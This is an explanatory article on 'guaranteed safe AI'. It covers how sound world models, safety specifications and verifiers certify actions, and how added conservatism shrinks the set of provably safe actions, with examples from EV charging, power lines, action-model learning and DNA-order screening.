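# The tradeoff between conservatism and usefulness in world models used to verify safety

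## Checking an AI system's actions against a model of the world

Some proposals for making AI safe would let an AI system take an action only if a checking procedure can prove, from a mathematical description of what the action may cause, that the outcome will be acceptable. Engineers already check some aircraft controllers in roughly this way, but the proposals would extend the method to far more capable systems in far less orderly surroundings. In these settings, a description broad enough to include everything that might happen may leave no useful action that anyone can prove safe, while a narrower one allows useful actions but may omit what actually happens. Increasing the description's conservatism, meaning how far it extends beyond what can really happen, therefore usually reduces the system's usefulness, meaning how well it can do its task with only the actions that pass the check.

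Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where they name the family of such proposals "guaranteed safe AI". They argue that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. To get a guarantee that also covers untested situations, they combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

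### One action, from proposal to proof

Researchers are trying this out on electricity grids, among other places. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of the programme's projects, on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Great Britain. Learning methods exist for this, but grid operators have not adopted them because the methods lack safety guarantees.

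In a hypothetical example, 40 households on a street each own an electric car, and the street's transformer can supply 35 cars charging at once. At 11 p.m., an AI controller proposes to start charging every car that is plugged in.

The world model is a mathematical description of what may happen if the controller takes a given action. It needs only details that affect safety, so it includes the number of cars but not their colour. Suppose past records support a model in which each owner plugs in their car on a given night with probability 0.7, independently of the neighbours.

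The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often with a maximum probability for the others. Here it might allow at most a 1% chance of overloading the transformer that night. Because this rule concerns the transformer and not merely the command, nobody can check it without a world model. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier that lacks one can handle only rules about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. Specifications can also be subtler than a single limit. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, gives the example of a bound on the probability that a controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. (A transformer may fail on a hot night with no cars charging at all, and a rule of this form would not count that failure against the controller.)

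The verifier is the procedure that tries to prove that the action meets the specification in the world model. On this street, it only has to calculate the probability that 36 or more of the 40 owners plug in. That probability is about 0.26%, which is below 1%, so the action passes.

Realistic proofs would be much harder to find, and Dalrymple wants advanced AI systems to find them. Each proof would come with a certificate, a record complete enough for a very simple program to confirm the result. Checking a formal proof can take as little as a few hundred lines of human-written code, so nobody has to trust the AI that produced it. People would still have to trust the world model and the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (May 2026), Ammann expects the need for trust to concentrate on these two as proof search scales up.

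In the formal version, which Dalrymple and colleagues put in an appendix, the world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A$ the set of actions, and $O$ the set of observations the system can make. $\Delta$ stands for "probability distributions over" and $\mathcal{P}$ for "sets of". Given the current state and an action, the model therefore returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation and the next state. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions from the history so far) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. The street example is about the smallest possible case, since its policy takes one action and its set holds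 one distribution.

### What makes a model sound

The 0.26% is a fact about the model. The residents can use it to draw conclusions about their transformer only if the outcomes the model allows include everything that can really happen. A model with this property is sound. It is also called a sound over-approximation, because it normally allows other outcomes too. If the verifier shows that every allowed outcome is acceptable, the real outcome is acceptable as well, because it is one of them.

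Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition exactly in a footnote. Let $X$ be the set of real states and $f : X \to \Delta X$ the real dynamics, which take each state to a distribution over next states. Let $A$ now stand for a smaller set of model states, with dynamics $g : A \to \Delta A$ of their own. A relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}A$ labels each real state with one or more model states. The model is a sound abstraction if

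$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

where the types fit only if one reads each composition from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and the modeller then translates the result into model terms. On the right, the modeller translates the present state first and the model takes the step. Whatever turns up on the left must also turn up on the right.

An example with four states shows how the condition can fail and then hold. The transformer can be cool, warm, hot or failed, and the only action considered is "charge the cars for an hour". Under this action, a cool transformer becomes warm, a warm one stays warm, a hot one fails, and a failed one stays failed. Nothing here is random, so each distribution puts all its weight on one state. The modeller wants a simpler model with two states, in which OK stays OK and FAILED stays FAILED from hour to hour.

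Under the natural labelling, cool, warm and hot transformers all count as OK. A more cautious labelling marks a hot transformer as both OK and failed, as if it might have failed already.

| Real state before | Real state after | Label of the state after | Model's result, if hot is OK | Model's result, if hot is OK or FAILED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool | warm | OK | OK | OK |
| warm | warm | OK | OK | OK |
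| hot | failed | FAILED | OK | OK or FAILED |
| failed | failed | FAILED | FAILED | FAILED |

Soundness requires the model's results to include the label in the third column. The natural labelling violates this condition in the row for the hot transformer, where the real system fails but the model predicts no failure. A verifier using that model would prove that charging from a hot start is safe and issue a valid certificate, but the transformer would burn out. Approving an unsafe action is called a false acceptance. The cautious labelling satisfies the condition in every row. With it, the verifier can still approve charging from a cool or warm start, but not from a hot one.

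### True, but not provable

The cautious labelling can cause a false rejection, in which the verifier refuses a safe action. For example, the controller might propose leaving the cars off for an hour. In reality, a hot transformer would then cool to warm, and no harm would follow. In the model, a hot transformer still has both labels and the action changes neither, so FAILED remains among the results and the verifier cannot approve even this action.

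Logicians call a system of reasoning sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The two-state model with the cautious labelling is sound but incomplete. Adding a third model state, HOT, that leads to FAILED under charging and to OK under waiting would let the verifier tell the two actions apart. This requires knowing how hot transformers behave and having a verifier that can handle the extra states, which is trivial with only four states. Dalrymple and colleagues note that, in general, a more abstract set of states can make verification more tractable but the predictions less accurate.

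The verifier can also cause incompleteness by failing to find a proof that exists, which is fairly common even with ordinary software. A refusal looks the same from the outside whether the search missed a proof or no proof exists, but a better search helps only in the first case.

A sound model does not have to be precise. Suppose a model predicts only that the transformer's temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the actual temperature peaks at 41. The prediction is correct, and it is enough for the verifier to approve the action if the specification sets the limit at 60. If the limit is 45, the verifier cannot approve the action, even though the transformer would have been fine. A verifier using a model that predicts a peak of exactly 41 degrees would approve it, but that approval would be wrong if the temperature ever reached 46. A guarantee depends first on the model being sound,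 but precision is still useful because it reduces false rejections.

### Two ways of not knowing

The weakest part of the street's world model was the figure of 0.7. Probability is one way to represent ignorance: the modeller does not know how many owners will plug in, but assigns a likelihood to each number. This is Bayesian uncertainty, in which probabilities express degrees of belief. The other way is nondeterminism, which lists the possibilities and attaches no likelihoods to them. It suits what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nothing justifies one set of probabilities over another. (In everyday speech "nondeterministic" often just means random. Here it means the opposite of assigning odds.)

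In this example, the verdict depends on whether the world model assigns probabilities. If the model allows any number of cars from 0 to 40 and assigns no probabilities, the verifier must reject the action, because the transformer overloads when all 40 plug in. The world model in the formal definition can also combine the two approaches, because it returns a set of distributions. Suppose we know from the records only that each owner plugs in with some probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The verifier must then check the worst distribution in the set. At 0.8, the chance of an overload is about 7.6%, so the action that passed comfortably at 0.7 fails the 1% limit.

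Using probabilities lets more actions through, but the 0.26% figure depends on the owners deciding independently. If the electricity company announces a cheap rate from 11 p.m., they may all plug in together, which would make the figure worthless. The nondeterministic model already covers that case, but it gives a very unlikely coincidence the same weight as the events of an ordinary day.

Dalrymple argues that a modeller who knows nothing cannot always spread probability evenly, because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, nor even a standard notion of size from which to define an even spread. Even in simple cases, the answer can depend on which quantity the modeller spreads belief over. Suppose someone knows only that a full charge takes between one and ten hours. Spreading belief evenly over the hours gives an 11% chance of finishing within two hours, while spreading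 it evenly over the charging rate gives 56%. For this reason, Dalrymple would not rely on probability alone, and Ammann keeps both kinds of uncertainty in the programme's current plans.

The main practical reason to use nondeterminism in a world model is to represent people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, some perhaps random, and requiring the verifier to establish safety for every combination. The model stays readable because it doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

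### "If feasible"

The paper's Definition 3.1 sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system. The specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and these effects should be "conservatively overapproximated" if feasible.

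A proof about the model also holds for the world if the model over-approximates the world, but the definition requires over-approximation only where it is achievable. A system could therefore meet the definition with an unsound model, and its certificate would then prove a result only about the model.

Whether over-approximation is feasible depends a good deal on the setting. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they have for some aircraft and self-driving cars, but perhaps not for systems that deal directly with human users, ecosystems or the world economy. They place models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law at the ambitious end of their ranking of world models. Such models would require immense computation, and physical laws alone would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, for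 example, because that also depends on facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among its research directions but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". ARIA describes the ability to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains" as a goal of the theoretical work it funds, not yet a result.

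Learning the model from experience might reduce the labour. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction of it for the verifier. It cites work in which researchers could measure the abstraction's error. A measured error is better than an unknown one, but it amounts to containment only if the error bound also holds in situations the agent has not yet met.

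Someone has to decide which events on the street the model allows at 11 p.m. These could include a cheap-rate announcement, a meter that reports 30 cars when 38 are charging, or a visitor who plugs in a forty-first car. If the modeller leaves out an event and it happens, the proof does not apply to that night. Each event the modeller includes gives the verifier another case to check, so the set of actions that pass, called the certified set, can only stay the same or shrink.

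## How pessimism shrinks the set of provably safe actions

A short proof shows why adding possibilities to a model never lets more actions pass. Let $U$ be the uncertainty set, the collection of models against all of which an action must be safe. (On the street, $U$ could hold one model for each plug-in probability from 0.6 to 0.8.) Let $P_m(\text{harm} \mid a)$ be the probability, under model $m$, that action $a$ leads to an unacceptable outcome, and let $\tau$ be the highest such probability that the specification tolerates. The certified set is then

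$$C(U) = \{a : P_m(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \tau \text{ for every } m \in U\}.$$

Enlarging the uncertainty set $U$ can remove actions from the provably safe set $C(U)$ but cannot add any. If $U'$ contains $U$, an action in $C(U')$ meets the limit under every model in $U'$, and therefore under every model in $U$, so it is also in $C(U)$.

Soundness follows in the same way. If the true model $m^*$ is in $U$, every action in $C(U)$ meets the limit under $m^*$, so its real probability of harm is at most $\tau$. If $m^*$ is outside $U$, this argument fails, although an action in $C(U)$ may still be safe.

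Usefulness is the value of the best action in $C(U)$, so it cannot rise when $C(U)$ shrinks. Every action is certified when the uncertainty set is empty, because there is no model under which an action could fail. If the set contains every conceivable model, no action is certified, because any action does harm under at least one of them. The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. A new model removes an action only if the action breaks the limit under that model, so adding some models does not reduce usefulness.

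### A power line and a hospital

Suppose a power line has a nominal capacity of 100 MW, but its real capacity is uncertain. The specification requires the load to stay within the line's capacity. If the engineer allows for an error of 10% either way, the uncertainty set runs from 90 to 110 MW. The verifier then certifies loads up to 90 MW, which covers the 60 MW needed by a hospital at the far end. The lowest capacity in the set determines this limit, so adding a capacity of 150 MW would not change it.

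Suppose the true capacity is 90 MW, which the engineer does not know.

| Error allowed | Certified loads | Result if the true capacity is 90 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | up to 95 MW | Unsound: a load of 93 MW passes and overloads the line |
| 10% | up to 90 MW | Sound, with no safe load refused |
| 40% | up to 60 MW | Sound, and just enough for the hospital |
| 50% | up to 50 MW | Sound, but no certified load serves the hospital |

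Any allowance from 10% to 40% is both sound and useful. This range narrows as the line's true capacity falls towards 60 MW. At 55 MW, no allowance is both sound and useful, but refusing the hospital is then correct because the line cannot carry the hospital's load.

The engineer has to choose the allowance without knowing the line's true capacity. If the evidence shows only that the capacity is between 50 and 110 MW, the only sound choice is to plan for 50, and the hospital gets no supply even if the line could have carried it. Lowering the allowance to 40% would let the line supply the hospital, but only by dismissing the lowest possible capacities without evidence. A test showing that the line can carry at least 70 MW would also allow the supply, and the guarantee would still hold because the test rules out only false models.

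### Three reasons for the same refusal

In the 50% case, the refusal comes from conservatism in the model, which allows for capacities the line does not have. Conservatism in the specification can have the same effect. Suppose the engineer allows only 10% error, but the rule caps the load at 60% of capacity. The limit is then 54 MW, so the verifier refuses the hospital again, although 60 MW would not overload the line under any model in the set.

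The verifier can also be conservative by failing to prove a true claim. Suppose the hospital draws between 40 and 60 MW, and a factory on the same line has agreed to keep their combined draw at 80 MW. This is safe if the capacity is at least 90 MW. But a simple verifier might bound each customer separately and add the hospital's maximum of 60 MW to the factory's maximum of 40. The sum is 100 MW, so the verifier would fail to prove that the draw is safe. That combination cannot occur, because the factory draws 40 MW only when the hospital also draws 40.

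Each source of conservatism has its own remedy. Narrowing the model requires evidence about the line. Loosening the specification means accepting more risk or deciding that the rule was stricter than necessary. Better proof methods take more computing time but don't reduce safety. An engineer can look for the cause by having the verifier search for a counterexample, a model in the set under which the action breaks the rule. If the verifier finds one, the proof search is not the cause, and the engineer can check whether that model is realistic and whether the outcome would be unacceptable. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the search may be the cause.

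Small margins set by different people also multiply. Suppose the modeller allows 20% error, the specification keeps loads 20% below capacity, and the verifier's rough arithmetic loses another 10%. The highest certified load is $100 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 57.6$ MW. Any one of these margins alone would have left at least 80 MW, so the combined margin can be large even if each person's choice was reasonable. Structural engineers try to control the overall margin by calculating it from probabilities.

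### When doing nothing is unsafe

Doing nothing can also fail certification. In the power line example, a load of zero always passes, but only because the specification covers the line and not the hospital's patients. If the specification also requires the hospital to receive its 60 MW, then a 10% allowance certifies loads from 60 to 90 MW, and a 50% allowance certifies no load at all, including zero. The hospital will still receive some load, or none, and the verifier cannot guarantee that the outcome is safe.

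Doing nothing is also an action whose effects the model has to predict, so more pessimism can remove it from the certified set. If a car's controller finds no certified action on a motorway and sends no command, the car carries on at speed with nothing steering it. Stopping in the lane may cause a collision from behind. A ventilator controller that stops driving the pump will kill a patient who cannot breathe unaided. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot among pedestrians, but if it keeps stopping it may never reach its destination.

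Dalrymple suggests counting only harm to people who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing. Inaction then always passes, so the certified set is never empty, but for the ventilator the rule certifies letting the patient die. The designer also has to define "doing nothing", since holding the pump at its last setting and switching it off have very different results.

### Learning safe actions from past plans

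Researchers in automated planning have proved how much a particular kind of caution reduces usefulness. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) consider an agent that has to reach a goal without being told how its actions work. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true. The agent has only records of plans that succeeded, perhaps under a human operator, and these include the full state before and after every step. It may not experiment, because a failed action could do too much harm. Their example is a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside someone's body.

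Let $s$ and $s'$ be the states before and after a recorded use of action $a$. The records then bound the unknown preconditions and effects:

$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap s, \qquad \bigcup (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \text{eff}(a).$$

A fact that was absent before some successful use of an action cannot be a precondition, so the true preconditions are among the facts that held every time. A fact that became true during some use must be an effect. The method cautiously treats every fact that always held beforehand as a precondition and counts only recorded changes as effects.

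Stern and Juba illustrate this with a truck, a package and locations A, B and C. In the first recorded plan, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. The package was at B during the first drive, so the learned model permits driving from A to B only when the package is at B. The model also has no entry for picking up a package at A, so the agent is not allowed to do it. A second plan removes the unnecessary condition on driving.

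Every plan built from such a model works in reality. The learned preconditions include all the true ones, so the agent can carry out any action the model permits. The learner may miss an effect, but only one that never changed anything in the records. Suppose picking up the package also locks the truck's doors, but the doors were already locked before every recorded pickup. The learner leaves the locking out of the action's effects, but it makes "doors locked" a precondition. The doors are therefore locked before and after any pickup in a plan, as the model predicts. The same argument applies at each step, so the plan reaches its goal.

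In the notation above, $U$ is the set of all action models consistent with the records, and $\tau$ is zero. Each new record can remove models from $U$, which lets the certified set grow. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) proves that the best safe model permits exactly those transitions that every consistent model permits. (The paper calls such a model sound, applying the word to the transitions it permits rather than the outcomes it covers.) A model that permits nothing is also safe, so safety alone does not make a model useful. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) had already shown that no safe model consistent with the same records can permit more than the learned one. The lost usefulness therefore comes from not knowing which consistent model is true, and a better learner could not recover it from the same records.

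### How many plans are enough

The agent can fail to solve a solvable problem because the records lack an action it needs, or because they show the action in too few situations. Stern and Juba bound this loss by assuming that new problems come from the same probability distribution as the recorded ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent will miss at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of solvable problems if the number of recorded plans $N$ satisfies

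$$N \ge \frac{(2\ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of state variables and $d$ the largest number of values a variable can take. The truck example has 12 actions and two variables, with at most four values each. Setting $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to 5% gives about 7,300 plans.

Much of this number comes from learning each action separately, so the agent learns nothing about driving from B to C when it drives from A to B. Juba and colleagues instead learn one rule for driving between any two places. For a very similar delivery problem, their bound at the same 5% levels is 324 plans. Both figures are enough for any distribution of problems, and a typical case may need far fewer plans. In tests on 12 standard planning domains, their method recovered the true model from one plan in 11 domains and from two plans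 in the other.

These tests had noiseless records and actions with simple, fixed effects. The experimenters also knew the true model and stopped when the learned one matched it, which nobody could do in real use. An agent that sees only successes can't be sure that all its learned preconditions are necessary, so it usually can't tell when it has finished learning.

Even when an agent misses few solvable problems, a large share of its refusals can be mistaken. Suppose 90% of problems are solvable and the agent fails to find a plan for 5% of those. It then returns no plan for 14.5% of all problems. By Bayes' rule, which Stern and Juba use for this calculation, 31% of these refusals are mistaken. If 99% of problems are solvable, the share rises to 83%.

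Plans remain safe even when new problems differ from old ones, because the proof that every plan works does not rely on the distribution of problems. The agent may refuse most of the new problems, but any plan it produces will still succeed. This holds only if the true model is among those the learner considers. Suppose that dropping a fragile package breaks it, and no variable records whether a package is fragile. A learner that has seen only sturdy packages may then permit a drop that breaks a fragile one. Aineto and Scala's algorithm can sometimes detect such errors, because contradictory records leave no consistent model, but a set of models that lacks the true one may still fit every record so far.

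### What richer models cost

Learning gets harder when actions depend on quantities. Suppose an action moves one worker between farms, and it has been recorded succeeding with 2 workers and with 11 at the first farm. If each precondition is a linear limit on the quantities, the agent can safely use the action with any number in between. It must refuse at 12, even though the action really requires only one worker there. In *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023), Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues extend this idea to several quantities at once by permitting an action only within the smallest convex region that contains all the recorded points. Their improved algorithm, N-SAM\*, can use an action that appears only once in the records, and they prove that no safe learner can permit more from the same data.

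They also show that no number of examples can guarantee useful learning for every distribution of cases, even when the rule is as simple as $x \le y$. For example, all the cases might lie on a circle well inside the permitted region. For any new point on the circle, some straight boundary would exclude it while including every point seen so far, so a safe learner has to refuse it. This is a worst case, and real data are usually easier to learn from.

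Mordoch and colleagues compared their methods with PlanMiner, a learner without a safety guarantee. These are their results for Counters, a benchmark whose states consist entirely of numbers:

| Recorded plans | Valid uses permitted by N-SAM\* | Valid uses permitted by PlanMiner | Share of PlanMiner's permitted uses that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 40% | 93% |
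| 40 | 57% | 100% | 84% |
| 80 | 64% | 100% | 83% |

Every use that N-SAM\* permitted was valid. In another benchmark, Depots, it permitted at most 36% of valid uses, while PlanMiner permitted all of them after two plans and made no errors, so caution can also rule out many valid uses without preventing any errors. In Farmland, however, 43% of the uses that PlanMiner permitted after 80 plans were invalid. These percentages do not translate directly into the share of tasks an agent can no longer complete, because it needs only one way to reach its goal, but a single missing step can block a long plan.

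Some of the needless preconditions were odd. In a Minecraft task, the goal was to make a pogo stick, so nobody in the records ever acted while owning one. As a result, the learned model included not having a pogo stick as a precondition for every action. In a delivery task, the records never showed anyone driving an empty truck, so the learned model did not allow it.

A safe learner needs even more data when actions have conditional effects, which occur only in certain circumstances. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) gives an algorithm for this case, but the number of plans it needs grows exponentially with the number of facts in a condition. The paper proves that no safe learner can avoid this growth. If noise randomly corrupts the records, Juba and colleagues expect that a learner could at best be safe with high probability. If the world is also random and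 the error rates are unknown and vary from fact to fact, they think learning a safe model may be impossible.

Failed actions can help explain a refusal. Aineto and Scala use them, along with successes, to build a second, optimistic model that permits every transition allowed by at least one consistent model. If the cautious model yields a plan, the plan will work. If even the optimistic model yields none, the problem has no solution. When only the optimistic model yields a plan, the agent refuses because it has too little evidence, and more might help. In their tests on four domains, the optimistic model generally predicted more accurately early in learning whether an action would succeed, but the cautious model overtook it as examples accumulated.

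An agent could collect that evidence by trying actions out. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) does this for conditional effects and for effects that apply to whole groups of objects. Stern and Juba rule out such exploration because the agent cannot certify an action whose result it doesn't know. Under their rule, someone else must already have risked trying every action the agent uses.

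## How advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose to set the level of caution

Unlike Stern and Juba, Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to take actions that nobody has tried, such as new ways of balancing a power grid. The world model must therefore predict the effects of new actions without ruling out useful ones. They give no formula for how cautious the model should be. They and other advocates instead suggest ways to make it less cautious in some places and keep it strict in others, and each depends on an assumption about the world.

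### Leaving things out

A modeller can leave out whatever is irrelevant to the specification. Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper and now directs ARIA's programme, gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its engineers trained it in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. They represented the rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat many human players. But nobody has certified a limit on the error in this simplified model, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful without showing that it is sound.

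A detail omitted from a model may turn out to matter. Proofs about software usually leave out the physics of the computer, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it has no permission to change. The proof about the software is still correct, but its model doesn't include such bit flips.

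The designer can also keep a narrow model and forbid the system to act outside it. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the specification require the system to stay where current theories are known to be accurate. On the street with the electric cars, an engineer who has tested the transformer model only up to 30 degrees could ban charging on hotter nights. The model then doesn't have to predict the effects of charging in a heatwave, but the residents cannot charge their cars during one. Someone must separately establish that the transformer is safe in a heatwave with no cars charging.

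### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked as intended. The last column below describes what people would have to trust in each case.

| Level | World model | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | The training process |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | The simulator's predictions |
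| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | The learning method and the tests |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | The experts |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law | The physical theory and the measured starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

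No physical action is safe in every conceivable world, so Level 5 works only for specifications that do not depend on the world, such as a rule that a new program must return the same outputs as the one it replaces.

These levels measure how well people can justify a model, not how conservative it is. An audited model of a power line might assume a 5% or a 50% error in the line's capacity. Greater rigour can make a model less conservative if better evidence lets the engineer rule out low capacities.

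One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for a system's sensors but think social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously. On the street, the transformer's heating follows well-understood physics, while the owners' habits have to be estimated from records. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of an overload is at most 0.3% if the model of the owners is right, and the modeller thinks there is a 5% chance that it is wrong. The total chance of an overload could then be as high as about 5.3%, and a perfect model of the physics would barely reduce it. To meet a 1% limit, the modeller needs better evidence about the owners or a model that allows for more of their possible behaviour.

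The paper includes a simple way to put doubt about the model into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With one step per hour and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this gives 97.6% for a day but only 49% for 30 days. The calculation assumes that someone can justify the value of $\epsilon$, which is hard for situations nobody has observed.

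### When people can be given probabilities

When the model treats human behaviour as nondeterministic, Dalrymple would search for the worst combination of people's choices and keep probabilities for the rest of the model. This can be very restrictive when many people are involved, and good records may justify assigning probabilities to their choices instead.

Suppose an electricity company supplies 40,000 homes like those on the street, each with one car and a 0.7 chance of plugging it in, independently of the others. Under a nondeterministic model, the company needs enough capacity for all 40,000 cars. Under a probabilistic model, it can keep the chance of an overload below 1% with capacity for about 71% of them. Meeting the same limit for the street's 40 homes takes capacity for 85% of the cars, because chance variations cancel out less in a small group.

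A cheap-rate announcement would break the assumption of independence, but the company could account for this by modeling the announcement as nondeterministic and everything else with probabilities. If each owner plugs in with probability 0.95 after an announcement, the company needs capacity for about 95% of the cars. On nights when it knows there will be no announcement, 71% is enough. The model would also have to include anything else that affects many owners at once, such as a storm warning.

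Ammann doesn't expect guaranteed safe AI to suit problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless those actions average out over a large population. She also thinks it is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

### Limiting the harm that the system adds

A specification lets more actions pass if it limits the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. But even this limit can be impossible to meet if the situation is already dangerous. Suppose the transformer has a 2% chance of failing on a hot night even with no cars charging. If the specification allows at most a 1% chance of failure, no plan can pass, including one that charges no cars.

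Dalrymple's bound on harm relative to doing nothing helps here because it excludes failures that would have happened anyway. If charging causes the transformer to fail on 0.4% of nights when it would otherwise have survived, the plan meets a 1% limit on added harm.

Such a bound can still reject a plan that reduces the total risk. Suppose the controller could support the grid by drawing power from the cars' batteries, and this would prevent failures on 1.1% of nights but cause new ones on 0.6%. The overall failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%. Under a 0.5% limit on added harm, the verifier would have to reject the plan, because the limit counts only the new failures. The model also has to predict what would have happened on the same night under a different action, and nobody can observe both outcomes to check the prediction.

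The bound also lets a ventilator controller do nothing while a patient dies. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a definition of harm that could avoid this problem. The modeller gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for what is normal or expected in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. If the default for a ventilator patient is survival, both switching off the pump and failing to start it count as harm.

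The choice of default helps set the level of caution, because a higher default makes more outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm a starting point and expect it to be hard to apply in a complex world model.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A world model that is usually accurate may be good enough if the system can detect in time when it is not. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong. In their example of a self-driving car, the model covers certain roads, weather and behaviour by other drivers. If the monitors predict that conditions will leave this range, the car switches to a backup system with a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again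 or move to a safe state.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the ARIA programme proposes that the monitor focus on the facts the safety proof relies on. For a system that controls electric car charging on a street, these might include the transformer's temperature and the number of cars charging. If the transformer warms faster than the model allows, the controller can stop charging before the transformer overheats. A wrong probability for a rare event is harder to detect, because a long period without an overload is consistent with both a tiny risk and a moderate one.

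Monitoring depends on detecting the model's error before it causes harm, and on having a backup that still works when the main model has failed. It offers little protection when a single action can do irreversible harm, such as when a company sends a customer the DNA for a dangerous virus and only later finds evidence that its model was wrong.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA with almost any sequence, and some have machines that make it on site. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. Their specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic chemicals and to accept those that could benefit health, so a system that refused everything would not meet it.

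Ammann argues that a guarantee does not require a precise prediction of how dangerous a virus is, which some critics say would mean simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule. Her reason is that a virus cannot infect a person without entering a human cell. Her screen would pair each protein that a viral sequence codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, it would model a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius to check whether the viral protein could help the virus get in. The screen would refuse any sequence for which this might happen.

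Ammann counts this as a sound over-approximation. Her reasoning amounts to a chain of inclusions:

$$\{\text{can infect humans}\} \subseteq \{\text{can enter human cells}\} \subseteq \{\text{might enter, according to the model}\}.$$

If both inclusions hold, refusing everything in the last set also refuses everything in the first. The screen does not have to predict whether the virus would multiply or how ill it would make someone, because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous. These are the verdicts on four viruses if the model predicts entry correctly:

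| Sequence | Can it enter human cells? | Is it dangerous? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus that infects only bacteria | No | No | Accept |
| Human influenza virus | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Harmless virus that delivers a gene therapy | Yes | No | Refuse, a false rejection |
| Virus that destroys wheat | No | Yes, through the food supply | Accept, a false acceptance |

Ammann acknowledges that the screen would rule out some helpful gene therapies. Many of these use a modified virus to carry a working gene into the patient's cells, and a screen that models only entry into cells cannot distinguish that virus from influenza.

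The wheat virus passes because the screen is designed as if all harm came from viruses infecting human cells. For the same reason, the screen misses a gene that bacteria could use to make a toxin, although the paper's specification covers toxic substances. A complete screen would need a separate model for each of these routes to harm.

The second inclusion depends on which biology the model represents. Influenza attaches to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included the surface proteins without their sugars could miss it. HIV normally uses two human proteins in turn to enter a cell, so testing one pair of proteins at a time might wrongly rule out entry. The screen could avoid this error by refusing any sequence whose proteins bind to a human cell, but it would then refuse more harmless sequences.

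Ammann uses this broader test in a more ambitious version of the scheme. The test would flag sequences whose proteins bind to human membrane proteins strongly enough that they might help something enter a cell, including sequences that someone could produce by simple laboratory manipulation. Because this would catch many useful drugs, scientists would try to develop an antibody to neutralise each flagged protein. The screen would refuse a sequence only if they could not find one. A database would store the antibodies' designs so that clinics could make them when needed, and large-scale genetic monitoring would look for the flagged sequences in the outside world.

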